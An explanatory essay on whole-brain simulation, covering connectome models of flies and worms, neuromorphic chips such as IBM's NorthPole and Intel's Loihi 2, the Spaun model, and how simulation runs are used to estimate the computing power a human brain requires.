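IBM's next chip, NorthPole, came out in 2023 and was much closer to the kind of processor LeCun had thought might be useful. It kept TrueNorth's most successful idea, putting memory beside many small processing units, and still used numbers with few bits, but it dropped the spikes. Its units multiply and add ordinary numbers of 2, 4 or 8 bits, so engineers can run standard neural networks on it without converting them to spiking ones. Like TrueNorth, it only runs networks that have already been trained.

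The chip draws about 74 watts and has no external memory, according to *NorthPole*, an entry in a directory of neuromorphic hardware. In the fields for neurons and synapses, the entry lists "256 cores" and "224 MB on-chip SRAM". The chip has no neurons to count, so it can't easily be announced as matching a bee's brain.

NorthPole also shows why scaling by stored connections is a poor way to compare energy use. If all its memory held 4-bit weights, storing 10^14 of them would take about 220,000 chips and 16 megawatts, about 600 times as much power as TrueNorth. NorthPole draws more power because it does far more work per second. If it is 4,000 times faster, as the headline of TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth* claims, and draws about 1,000 times as much power per chip, it would use roughly a quarter of the energy for the same work.

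With NorthPole, IBM could now compare its chip with others on a standard network, ResNet-50, which is widely used for image recognition. Hettinga reports in *IBM's new chip architecture points to faster, more energy-efficient AI* that NorthPole ran it 25 times as energy-efficiently as common graphics processors made with the same 12-nanometre technology. This is better evidence than the TrueNorth comparisons because the graphics processors were running a network designed for such hardware.

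NorthPole's main limitation was memory. Modha told reporters in 2023 that it couldn't run GPT-4, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, though it could run many of the models that businesses needed. IBM addressed this by dividing a model among many chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (Modha, 2025) announced a system of 288 NorthPole cards for running large language models. With one chip per card, the system has about 65 gigabytes of on-chip memory.

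Modha wrote in *The Long Arc* in July 2026 that the US government had funded his group's work with more than $225 million since 2008. The following month he announced that he was running a startup.

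## Wiring and behaviour: what size alone leaves out

A simulated brain can have the right number of neurons and synapses and still fail because of how they connect. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) showed this with a model of a fruit fly's brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same neurons and the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions.

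Most of the large simulations since 2007 resemble the shuffled fly brain more than the intact one, because their programs set individual connections at random.

### Three ways to wire a network

| Wiring | What the builders specify | What they leave to chance or guesswork | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Numbers of neurons and synapses | Every individual connection | K computer, 2013 |
| Regional statistics | How likely one cell type or region is to connect to another | Which neurons within each group connect | Square millimetre of cortex, Digital Brain |
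| Connectome | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Synaptic strengths, delays and the neurons' electrical properties | Fruit fly |

Wiring statistics can be enough to answer a question about averages. The model of a square millimetre of cortex has eight groups of neurons, so it places its 0.3 billion synapses using 64 probabilities. *Scale without mechanism*, an essay otherwise critical of very large simulations, credits this model with the insight that the number of connections between the groups largely explains why neurons in different layers fire at different rates. But randomly drawn connections are unlikely to include the particular ones that a learned skill depends on.

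To measure a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The result is a matrix in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The matrix doesn't include how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how the receiving neuron responds.

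### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, fewer than the 512 that IBM researchers simulated in 1956. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. A laptop can run even a detailed model of these neurons, so computing power is not the obstacle. Yet no simulation has reproduced the worm's range of behaviour from its wiring. Real worms search for food, mate, lay eggs, sleep and learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill. Simulated worms mostly crawl, swim or steer towards a target, and their builders have usually built in part of that behaviour rather than deriving it all from the wiring.

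In early demonstrations by OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, the simulated body swam because the programmers provided the rhythm of its muscle contractions. In 2024 a group in Beijing connected a model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards a target much as a real worm does. This was a more complete loop between neurons and body, but the wiring diagram alone would not have been enough, and the group had also adjusted the model to match recordings of neural activity.

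One reason is that the diagram doesn't give the strength of a synapse, or even show reliably whether it excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons also respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a standard spiking network is the wrong kind of model for them. Modellers would need to know how each cell responds, but the cells are tiny and hard to record from. Modellers also can't average over many similar cells, because the 302 neurons belong to about 118 types.

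Some signals don't follow the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others' responses, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Even an accurate map of the synapses can't include these routes.

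### What the fly's wiring predicted

The fly model has about 420 times as many neurons as the worm, but it has been more successful at predicting experiments. Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation and the same settings. The strength of each connection was

$$w_{ij} = W_{\text{syn}}\, s_j\, A_{ij}$$

where $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, which the researchers inferred from its predicted transmitter. $W_{\text{syn}}$, the effect of a single synapse, was the only number they could adjust.

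With the settings used in a later version of the model, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same time. Most connections have fewer than 100 synapses, so a signal can cross the brain only where strong connections follow one another or many weaker ones converge on the same cell. This probably explains why shuffling was so destructive.

The model correctly predicted that ten types of neuron already known to take part in feeding would respond to sugar. It also correctly predicted that sugar on one side of the fly would activate the mouthpart neuron on the opposite side more strongly, a difference that bends the mouthparts towards the food. In a broader test, the team stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model and used light to activate the same types in living flies.

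| | Flies extended their mouthparts | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 95 percent of the types, but someone who predicted "no extension" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model's positive predictions are better evidence, since 10 of the 11 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. The result depended somewhat on how hard the team stimulated the model's neurons, with five more false positives at 200 hertz than at 50.

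The model's neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else is exciting it. The model therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which may start feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in real flies. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process signalling peptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced. This suggests that, as in the worm, chemical signalling not shown in the wiring also matters.

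The tests covered feeding and the grooming of the antennae, two behaviours with short paths from sensation to movement. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 neurons. The model does not learn, and Shiu and colleagues did not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. Mineault cautions that a map of connections without their strengths may explain less about the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part than it does in flies. Wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, and much of a fly's behaviour depends on it.

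### The fly connectome on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the fly model on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic chips. They repeated the sugar test and compared each neuron's firing rate with its rate in Brian 2, an ordinary simulation program. The rates largely agreed, and the team traced the differences to two simplifications it had made for the hardware. Because the comparison was with another simulation, it shows that the chips ran the model properly but adds no evidence about flies.

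The chips were much faster than Brian 2 when few neurons were active. The table gives slow-down factors.

| Activity | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test, about 0.1 hertz on average | 4.4 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| Every neuron at 1 hertz | 10.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Every neuron at 40 hertz | 14.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

Measured wiring was harder to fit on the chips than expected from its size alone. Most fly neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives input from 10,356 others, and each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Wang and colleagues saved space by letting inputs of equal strength to the same neuron share one record, so no neuron needed more than 165 records. Like recomputed synapses, shared records work only if the synapses' strengths stay fixed.

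Even so, each chip in the fly run held about 12,000 neurons. Intel's Hala Point machine has 1,152 of these chips and a rated capacity of 1.15 billion neurons, or about a million per chip. At the fly run's density, it would hold 96 fly brains, or 13 million neurons.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly that includes the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Programmers soon posted videos of the "fly brain" playing games. In *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*, Bentley (2026) reported on versions of Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that the model of over 166,000 neurons "can also play Super Mario 64".

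A fly's brain has no input for a game's picture and no output for a controller, so the programmers had to add both. In the Doom version, each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, as its developer explained in Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Other software has to translate the resulting activity into moves. If the programmers train that software or the model's connections, the skill may come from the training.

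Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version said that it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others. It made little use of the picture, so it had probably learned a sequence of movements for that song. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the network with backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks.

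Engineers have known since the early 2000s that a fixed random network can support many tasks if they train its output. The shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues used on their feeding circuit would therefore be a good check on the game-playing results. If a shuffled connectome learns to play as well as the real one, the fly's particular wiring contributed nothing to the performance.

The stronger claim is that someone has "uploaded" a fly, meaning transferred a working copy of its mind to a computer. Mineault rejected this, writing that "we have not uploaded flies". The connectome records the anatomy of one dead fly, but not the strengths of its synapses or the chemical state of its brain. Mineault was more hopeful about the new nerve-cord data, which lets researchers connect a simulated brain to a simulated body through the fly's own motor pathways. Getting this loop between brain and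 body to work with the connectome intact remains a research problem.

### Spaun and the argument from behaviour

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, started from the behaviour instead. In 2012 his group published Spaun, a spiking network of 2.5 million point neurons that sees images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks:

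- copying a digit in the style in which it was written
- recognizing digits
- learning by trial and error which of several choices pays best
- repeating a list
- counting
- answering questions about a list
- working out a rule from examples and applying it to new input
- completing a pattern, as in an intelligence test

A symbol at the start of each trial indicates the task, and nobody changes the model between tasks.

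Eliasmith's method, the Neural Engineering Framework, calculates the connections from the job that each part of the network has to do. Suppose a group of neurons represents a number $x$, and neuron $i$ fires at a rate $a_i(x)$. If the next group should represent some function of that number, such as its square, the designer finds weights $d_i$ for which

$$\sum_i d_i\, a_i(x) \approx f(x)$$

with the smallest possible squared error. Multiplying $d_i$ by a number that expresses how neuron $j$ in the next group responds to its input gives the strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$. Spaun's wiring is therefore neither random nor measured. Its designers used anatomy to decide which brain areas to include and how to link them, then calculated connections that would make each area do its assigned job.

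In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) complained that the models from IBM's SyNAPSE project and the Human Brain Project showed no interesting perception, movement or thought. That made them difficult to compare with much of what scientists know about brains, which comes from studying what people and animals do. Spaun's mistakes, by contrast, can be compared with people's. When it repeats a list, it remembers the first and last items better than those in the middle, as people do. IBM's larger cat-scale network had 640 times as many neurons as Spaun but performed no task, so it made no mistakes to compare.

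Eliasmith also argued that researchers should be able to vary a model's detail to suit the question. He distrusted projects that settle on one "correct" level of detail and expect behaviour to emerge from it.

Reproducing behaviour is a demanding test, but passing it doesn't show that a simulation works the way a brain does. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a report on brain emulation, notes that large language models reproduce some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's. By his definition, an emulation has to copy the architecture that produces the behaviour. Spaun shows that spiking neurons can perform the eight tasks when someone designs the connections, but not whether our brains perform them the same way. The fly model does far less, but its feeding response came from measured connections rather than designed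 ones, and the experiments could have shown it to be wrong.

### The case for full-scale networks

Supporters of large simulations have a good argument that does not depend on comparing a computer with an animal. Shrinking a network changes how it behaves, even if the modeller tries to compensate. van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014), in *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective connectivity*, worked out when compensation fails. In a simplified form, the average input to a neuron and the variance of that input are

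$$\mu = JK\nu + \mu_{\text{ext}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = J^2K\nu + \sigma^2_{\text{ext}}$$

where $K$ is the number of synapses per neuron, $J$ their strength and $\nu$ the activity of the sending neurons. The terms marked "ext" are input from outside the network.

Suppose a modeller halves $K$ to save memory and doubles $J$ to make up for it. The average input stays the same, but the variance from inside the network doubles, because it depends on the square of $J$. The modeller can compensate by making the outside input steadier, but only until no variation is left to remove. The smallest workable fraction of the original synapses is

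$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{int}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{int}} + \sigma^2_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{int}}$ is the variance from inside the full-size network.

For the square millimetre of cortex, the limit is about 0.9, because nine-tenths of the variance comes from inside the network. Removing a tenth of the synapses and strengthening the others to compensate therefore reaches the limit. Beyond that, the modeller has to accept a change in either the firing rates or the correlations, which measure how much neurons fire together. Strengthening the synapses by a smaller amount, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, keeps the variance steady but changes the feedback within the network and can make it oscillate. Correlations matter because learning rules such as the one in IBM's C2 respond to the relative timing of spikes.

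This is a strong argument for giving each neuron a realistic number of synapses, but a weaker one for simulating billions of neurons. Removing neurons while keeping $K$, the number of synapses per neuron, the same mainly increases correlations in inverse proportion to network size, which researchers can correct for within limits. A patch of about 100,000 neurons is big enough to include most of each neuron's synapses at realistic connection probabilities. Van Albada and colleagues write that their result sets no general minimum size for a valid model. Researchers should instead check each network near its natural size.

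By this standard, a network can have as many neurons as a human brain and still be a scaled-down model. In Fudan University's Digital Brain, for example, cortical neurons had perhaps a tenth of the synapses that real ones have. The limit of 0.9 applies to a different network, so we can't use it to work out exactly how much the missing synapses distorted the activity.

Markus Diesmann, who co-authored the scaling study and led the K computer simulation, made a broader claim to *New Scientist* in 2026, as his group prepared for its brain-scale simulation on JUPITER. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes him saying that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". *Scale without mechanism* reports that the remark was based on a comparison with large language models, which have features that smaller ones lack.

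The comparison with language models supports building larger networks only if they are also trained. A language model acquires its abilities as training adjusts its connections, and a huge one with random connections would produce gibberish. The largest spiking networks have had fixed synapses, and nobody has trained them to do anything. They may still show patterns of activity that a small patch can't produce, such as waves that travel between distant areas. *Scale without mechanism* accepts that such patterns will appear but argues that they explain little unless researchers can tell what causes them and whether real brains produce them in the same way.

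Thomas Nowotny, who had helped run the macaque cortex model on a single graphics processor, was more sceptical in the same *New Scientist* article. He thought "simulations of the size of a brain" were possible, but not "simulations of the brain". The fly results support this distinction, since shuffling the connections left the model the same size but almost always destroyed the feeding response. They don't contradict Diesmann, because a correctly wired network may also need to be large.

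According to Tangermann, the Jülich researchers plan to combine models of smaller brain regions into their simulation on JUPITER. If those models use measured connection statistics, as the group's earlier models of cortex did, the simulation will resemble a human cortex more closely than the randomly connected network they used to test the software. The individual connections will still be random, because nobody has mapped those of a human brain.

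## From a simulation run to an estimate of the brain's computing needs

Researchers and forecasters have repeatedly used a simulation of part of a brain to estimate how much computing speed a whole brain requires. The calculation is short:

$$R = \frac{S \times f}{\phi}$$

Here $S$ is the machine's speed in flop/s, $f$ is the slow-down factor, $\phi$ is the fraction of a brain simulated, and $R$ is the speed required to simulate the whole brain in real time. If a machine simulates a tenth of a brain 50 times slower than real time, simulating the whole brain in real time requires 500 times the machine's speed.

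This formula agrees with IBM's forecast that simulating a human cortex would need an exaflop machine, and with an estimate by Eugene Izhikevich. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a philosopher's review of the evidence, reports that Izhikevich expected a real-time simulation to need about a million processors, each running at 384 gigahertz, or 3.8 × 10^17 clock cycles per second in total. The formula gives 3.5 × 10^17 for his 2005 run, which used 27 processors at an assumed 3 gigahertz and ran 4.3 million times slower than real time.

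### When the formula works

The estimate is right only if the model contains everything that matters about a brain and the program uses the machine efficiently. The computation needed must also grow in proportion to the size of the simulation, and the fraction of the brain simulated must have one clear value.

If the model leaves out something a brain relies on, such as synapses that change with learning, $R$ is too low, because adding it would take more computation. $R$ is too high if the model includes detail that makes no difference to what a brain does. A single run may contain both errors.

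Inefficient software makes $R$ too high, because the formula counts the time processors spend waiting as computation the brain needs. For example, the 2018 rewrite of NEST lowered the estimate for the brain by more than 80 percent. Scaled to 10^14 synapses, the test on JUQUEEN, which had a peak speed of about 5.9 petaflop/s, gives 1.7 × 10^20 flop/s with the old version and 3.2 × 10^19 flop/s with the new one.

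The computing a simulation needs often doesn't grow in proportion to the network's size, so scaling up from one run can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Scaling up the laptop test by Kunkel and colleagues gives an estimate of 53 million laptop cores to run 10^14 synapses in real time, while scaling up the K run gives 15 billion cores. Most of the difference is the overhead of spreading a network over a large machine, which an estimate from a small run leaves out.

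An estimate from a large random network can instead be too high. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* points out that the brain's hierarchical organization could limit how many computer nodes have to communicate. A realistic network might therefore need less computing per synapse than the random one run on K.

With good software, a larger machine can simulate a proportionally larger network in about the same time. When Feng and colleagues enlarged their network and the LineShine machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the computing time per run stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. But the formula also holds only if a network of fixed size runs faster in proportion to the number of processors, which is harder to achieve. When CerebroSim simulated half a brain, its efficiency fell to 93 percent as the team went from 2,304 nodes to 9,216, and to 71 percent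 at 18,432. Each node had less computing to do, so the communication between nodes could no longer finish while the computing was under way. However large the budget, a machine with the speed $R$ might therefore never run the simulation in real time.

These errors don't cancel predictably, so a run shows only that a machine of a certain size can run a particular model at a certain speed. It gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the brain's computing needs. An upper bound would require knowing that the model left out nothing important, and a lower bound would require knowing that no better program or simpler model could do the same job.

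### What the K computer run implies

The 82,944 processors in K's 2013 run had a combined peak speed of about 1.06 × 10^16 flop/s, slightly less than the whole machine's. For each second of brain time, with a slow-down factor of 2,400, they could have done

$$1.06 \times 10^{16} \times 2{,}400 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The estimate for a whole brain then depends on the fraction.

- The network's 1.73 billion neurons are 2.0 percent of 86 billion, which gives 1.3 × 10^21 flop/s.
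- Its 10.4 trillion synapses are 10.4 percent of 10^14, which gives 2.4 × 10^20.
- They are 1.04 percent of 10^15, which gives 2.4 × 10^21.

One could also compare synaptic events, since K spent most of its time delivering spikes. With an average firing rate of 4.4 hertz, the network had 4.6 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. Carlsmith puts the whole brain at 10^13 to 10^15, because he thinks the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. By this measure, the "one percent" network had between 4.6 percent of a brain's synaptic events and more than four times as many as a brain, and the estimated requirement for a whole brain falls to between 5.5 × 10^18 and 5.5 × 10^20 flop/s.

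The highest of these estimates is about 440 times the lowest, although all of them use the same run, machine speed and slow-down factor. A network whose simulated neurons fire too often needs more computation but is no larger, so counting its neurons or synapses doesn't correct for the excess firing.

### Counting the operations directly

The alternative is to ignore the machine and count the arithmetic:

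$$\text{synapses} \times \text{firing rate} \times \text{operations per event}$$

Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses, each receiving spikes at 4.4 hertz, the firing rate in the K simulation. If processing a spike at a synapse takes one operation, the brain's computing needs come to 4.4 × 10^14 operations per second. The estimate from the K run for the same number of synapses was 2.4 × 10^20, about 550,000 times as much. Assuming 10^15 synapses multiplies both estimates by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same.

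One operation per event is a defensible minimum, since the program only has to add one weight. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades. With his lower firing rates, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 flop/s. Even at 100 operations per event, K's estimate would be 5,500 times the direct count.

The direct count assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike arrives. Some modellers instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of 1 millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is low largely because he counts events rather than time steps. IBM's C2 and NEST both handle synapses by events, so this choice can't explain the gap with K.

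A small part of the gap arises because the count of synaptic events leaves out neuron updates. Including them brings the total for the K run to 2.2 × 10^14 operations, about five times the synaptic events alone. But K could have done 2.5 × 10^19 operations in the time the run took, roughly 116,000 times as many as the equations required. Most of the remaining gap comes from moving data.

Supercomputers are much better at arithmetic than at fetching scattered data. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) compares five leading machines on two benchmarks. HPL, the benchmark used for the TOP500 list, solves dense equations, which let processors reuse the data they have fetched. LineShine reaches 81 percent of its peak speed on HPL. HPCG uses sparse equations, in which most of the numbers are zero and the rest are harder to fetch efficiently. On HPCG, LineShine reaches about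 1 percent of its peak speed, and the other four machines reach between 0.3 and 2.8 percent of theirs. CerebroSim's 1.1 percent on LineShine is therefore typical of programs that move a lot of data for each calculation.

Data movement of this ordinary kind might account for a factor of about 100 in K's case, leaving another factor of about 1,000 to explain. The comparison is rough because CerebroSim's speed includes every operation the program performed, while the count for K includes only the necessary ones.

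A benchmark for communication, traversed edges per second (TEPS), gives a similar result. It measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow each second. *Brain performance in TEPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimates that a human brain performs 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Carlsmith reports that the group also found about 1.7 billion TEPS per teraflop/s in a small sample of computers. From this ratio, it estimated that a computer matching the brain's TEPS would run at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 flop/s.

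K processed about 19 billion synaptic events per second of computing. If each event counts as one traversed edge, that is 1.8 million per teraflop/s, about 950 times fewer than in the sample. We should expect some shortfall, because following an edge is simpler than delivering a spike at the right time. Still, both benchmarks suggest that a large part of the gap came from the 2013 program and its random network, and that other programs could do much better on the same kind of machine.

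The direct count isn't enough to specify a computer either. At peak speed, 2.4 × 10^20 flop/s would take about 90 machines the size of LineShine, while 4.4 × 10^14 flop/s would take four of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. But four nodes have only 2.3 terabytes of memory, and storing the synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. Carlsmith gives the same caveat for his own figures, which assume adequate memory and communication.

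### The main runs compared

The table applies the formula to the largest or best-known runs. It uses the peak speed of the processors in each run and compares each model with a brain of 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. The values in the last column would be ten times higher for a brain with 10^15 synapses. Blank cells mean the published accounts give no figure. Fugaku's speed comes from Dongarra's figures, adjusted for the number of nodes in the run.

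| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron type | Peak speed (flop/s) | Slow-down factor | Requirement, scaled by neurons (flop/s) | Requirement, scaled by synapses (flop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | Point | | 4.3 million | | |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | Point | 5 × 10^14 | 83 | 4.0 × 10^18 | 4.6 × 10^17 |
| IBM Compass on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Planned chip's neurons | | 1,542 | | |
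| K, random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 1.06 × 10^16 | 2,400 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| K, cerebellum | 68 billion | about 5.8 trillion | Point | 1.06 × 10^16 | 416 | 5.6 × 10^18 | 7.6 × 10^19 |
| K, cortex | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 8.1 × 10^15 | 322 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | | 65 to 119 | | |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartmental | 4.9 × 10^17 | at most 32 | at most 1.5 × 10^23 | at most 6.0 × 10^22 |
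| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 2.2 × 10^18 | | | |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of about 130,000. Much of that difference comes from the compartmental neurons on Fugaku, but even among the runs with point neurons, the highest estimate is about 530 times the lowest. Those two estimates come from IBM's cat-scale network and K's random network, which had nearly the same number of synapses. Some of the difference between them may come from how active the networks were, but IBM didn't publish the firing rate that goes with its slow-down factor.

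The three K runs are the most useful comparison because they used the same hardware. If we scale by neurons, the random network implies a computing requirement about 230 times as high as the cerebellum model does. The cerebellum also appears to need less computing than the cortex if we scale by neurons, but more if we scale by synapses. Most cerebellar neurons have few inputs, so a model of either region is a poor guide to the computing needed to simulate the other.

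The estimate also depends on which machine speed is used in the formula. Fugaku sustained an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s in the mouse run, about 1.5 percent of its peak. Using that speed instead of the peak lowers the result from 6.0 × 10^22 to 9.0 × 10^20 flop/s. The lower figure estimates how many operations the program performs per second of brain time. The higher figure is closer to the peak speed a machine would need if it were no more efficient than Fugaku. Peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers. Dongarra lists a peak of 120.6 teraflop/s for a LineShine node with 64-bit numbers and 482.4 with 16-bit numbers, so an estimate could quadruple without any change in the simulation.

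CerebroSim should have been the best test because its network had the full number of neurons and synapses, so $\phi$ would be 1. But the formula can't be used without the simulated time. The requirement would be 6.4 × 10^21 flop/s if the run covered one second of brain activity, and 6.4 × 10^19 flop/s if it covered 100 seconds.

### How forecasters have used simulation runs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known early forecast, a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software). They mostly counted operations instead of scaling up from a simulation run. For each level of detail, they estimated the number of parts to simulate, the operations per part and the time steps per second. According to Carlsmith, the results ranged from 10^15 flop/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 flop/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

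They also polled participants informally at a workshop. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 flop/s for the three levels of detail that participants considered most plausible. Carlsmith found the lowest figure, for a spiking network, inconsistent with the roadmap's own method, since 10^15 parts, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19. Either value falls within the range of the point-neuron runs in the table. He also warned that the people at such a workshop were hardly a random sample. Still, the three estimates span seven orders of magnitude, so for these forecasters the choice of detail was a bigger uncertainty than the speed of any program.

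Carlsmith collected simulation builders' estimates but didn't use them for his main figure. The IBM group's 2009 paper implied that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 flop/s. Henry Markram had given 10^18 for a very detailed simulation and, in a 2018 talk, about 4 × 10^29 for a molecular one. The Fugaku run makes Markram's 10^18 figure look far too low. Even at its sustained speed, the run implies a requirement about 900 times as high, although its model used simpler dendrites than Blue Brain's.

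A 2009 news article reported Modha as saying that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith wasn't sure how Modha had arrived at this figure. It was probably Modha's 2007 projection from the rat-scale run, 36.8 petaflop/s, stated without its conditions about speed and firing rate, which makes it look like an estimate of what a brain can do.

Carlsmith had good reason to treat the runs cautiously. He noted that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling, and cited Izhikevich's simulation, which had to keep regenerating synapses because it couldn't store them. A slow-down factor from such a run partly measures the time spent making up for too little memory.

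*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote it, had worked on the fly model and the mouse cortex simulation. The report treats feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors as evidence that simulations can approach human scale "with simplified biophysical assumptions". It uses counts of operations to estimate the required speed and treats the answer as very uncertain. It describes the lack of data as a more fundamental problem than hardware, because recordings and wiring maps from the same animal are extremely rare.

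Jun Igarashi, who had helped adapt NEST to the K computer, based his 2025 projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations on technological trends in related fields. According to Feng and colleagues, he argues that spiking networks contain plenty of work that processors can do in parallel, and that programs benefit from dividing the network along the structures of the cortex and cerebellum. The cerebellum simulation on K, which was divided in this way, implies a lower requirement than the random network by either measure. This supports his point that the computing power needed depends on how well the software fits the brain's layout.

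### Simulating a brain and matching what it can do

All of these figures concern the computing power needed to run a model of a brain's parts, which could be very different from the computing power needed to do what a brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks would tell you how many are enough, but not how few would do. Likewise, a simulation that performed as well as a person would show that its computing speed is enough, which would put an upper limit on the minimum needed. None of the runs in the table performed that well, so they don't provide even that limit.

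He illustrates the possible error with a graphics processor, the V100, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it requires 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Its real capacity is about 10^14, some 200,000 times less. In another case, programmers simulated the 6502, a simple processor that originally ran at about 1 megahertz, transistor by transistor. On a computer running at about 1 gigahertz, the simulated chip ran at only 1 kilohertz.

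Carlsmith cites research suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent a few quantities, a digital computer could store those quantities directly without simulating most of the cells. AI systems already write software and solve competition mathematics problems, two of Carlsmith's example tasks, without simulating any biological neurons.

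There are also reasons to think matching a brain could take a lot of computation. Brains may exploit physical or chemical processes that use almost none of a cell's resources but take a digital computer many operations to reproduce. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the computation needed to simulate the relevant mechanisms would be a better guide.

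How much computing a system needs depends on its purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, its answer would probably be made up. Reproducing the memory itself would require simulating the mechanism that holds it, in whatever detail turns out to be necessary. The computing needed to imitate only the diary's style has little to do with the number of neurons in the writer's brain.

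The formula also leaves out the computation used to train a system, which can be far more than it takes to run it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. The networks in the table had not been through the training that a comparable ability might require.
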